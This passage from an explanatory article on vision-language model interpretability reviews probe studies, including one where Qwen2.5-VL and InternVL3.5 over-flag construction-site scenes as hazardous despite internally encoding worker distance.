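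Qwen3-VL's rate of change is only 2%, partly because Zhang picked questions on which its output barely moved. The other five models, with rates of 6% to 11%, are better evidence. But Zhang subtracts the rate of change from the probe's accuracy to get a "gap" of 0.66 to 0.71. This exaggerates the mismatch, because random guessing would already give an accuracy of 0.5.

Detecting a blur also doesn't show that the encoder recorded the information needed to answer the question. A probe could detect that a mug is out of focus even if the encoder recorded nothing about its colour. A model can also be right to give the same answer if the mug is still recognisable or the rest of the picture makes the answer clear. On POPE, a collection of questions about whether an object is present, Qwen3-VL was wrong on only 10.5% of the fifth of questions where its output changed least. The experiment therefore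 shows that the language model often fails to react to a change that the encoder registers, but not that each of those answers was given without using the picture.

### A worker near an excavator

A model can also use the information and still give the wrong answer because something else outweighs it. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* tested this with 355 pairs of building-site pictures. Each pair shows the same scene and pasted-in worker, once close to an excavator and once well clear of it. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 had to answer "hazard" or "safe".

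Qwen and InternVL both gave warnings much too often. Qwen labeled 74% of the far scenes hazardous, and InternVL labeled all of them hazardous. Yet linear probes could distinguish near from far scenes in held-out pairs. In Qwen, the probes' AUC reached about 0.70 in the vision encoder, even though they used averaged patches, and 0.82 in the language model. In InternVL, it reached 0.91.

The models did use some of this information. Qwen gave the near scene a higher hazard score in 79% of pairs, and InternVL did so in 73%. But having both a worker and an excavator in the picture had a much larger effect. Adding a distant worker to an empty scene raised Qwen's score 2.4 times as much as then moving the worker close to the machine, and InternVL's score 3.2 times as much. Without the worker, Qwen called only 11% of the scenes hazardous.

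To find where the decision forms, the study used activation patching, which copies vectors from one input's run into another's. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, patching tests whether information is enough to produce the behaviour, while amnesic probing removes information to test whether the model relies on it. Swapping the vectors at the last word of the prompt between near and far scenes reversed the difference in Qwen's scores, most strongly at layer 26 of 28. Information about distance therefore reaches the end of the model and affects the score. Disabling the eight attention heads that responded most to the difference shrank it by only about 11%, and the study found no single component that caused the false alarms.

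A higher threshold for "hazard" would solve part of the problem. In the set-up used for the interventions, Qwen's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on near and far scenes, was about 54%. The best possible threshold raised it to 65%, and a probe on the language model's vectors reached 75%. Moving the threshold closes about half of the gap (calculated here from those figures), and the rest comes from information that the score doesn't fully reflect.

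The researchers recovered some of this by shifting Qwen's late vectors in a direction associated with fewer false alarms whenever the probe indicated that the worker was far away. Qwen then cleared 58% of the far scenes while catching 78% of the near ones. Changing the threshold to catch the same share of near scenes would have cleared only 36% of the far ones. Making the same shift in every picture worked about as well as changing the threshold, so the gain came from the probe's information about distance. The shift didn't change InternVL's answers at any strength tested.

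The probe didn't work on ordinary photographs. On 140 unedited pictures that all showed both workers and excavators, its AUC was 0.52, while Qwen labeled only 8 of the 70 safe scenes as safe. The edited pictures always showed one upright worker on level ground, and the probe may have learned a cue that works only in such scenes. The study therefore hasn't shown that the model has the information needed to avoid these false alarms on real building sites.
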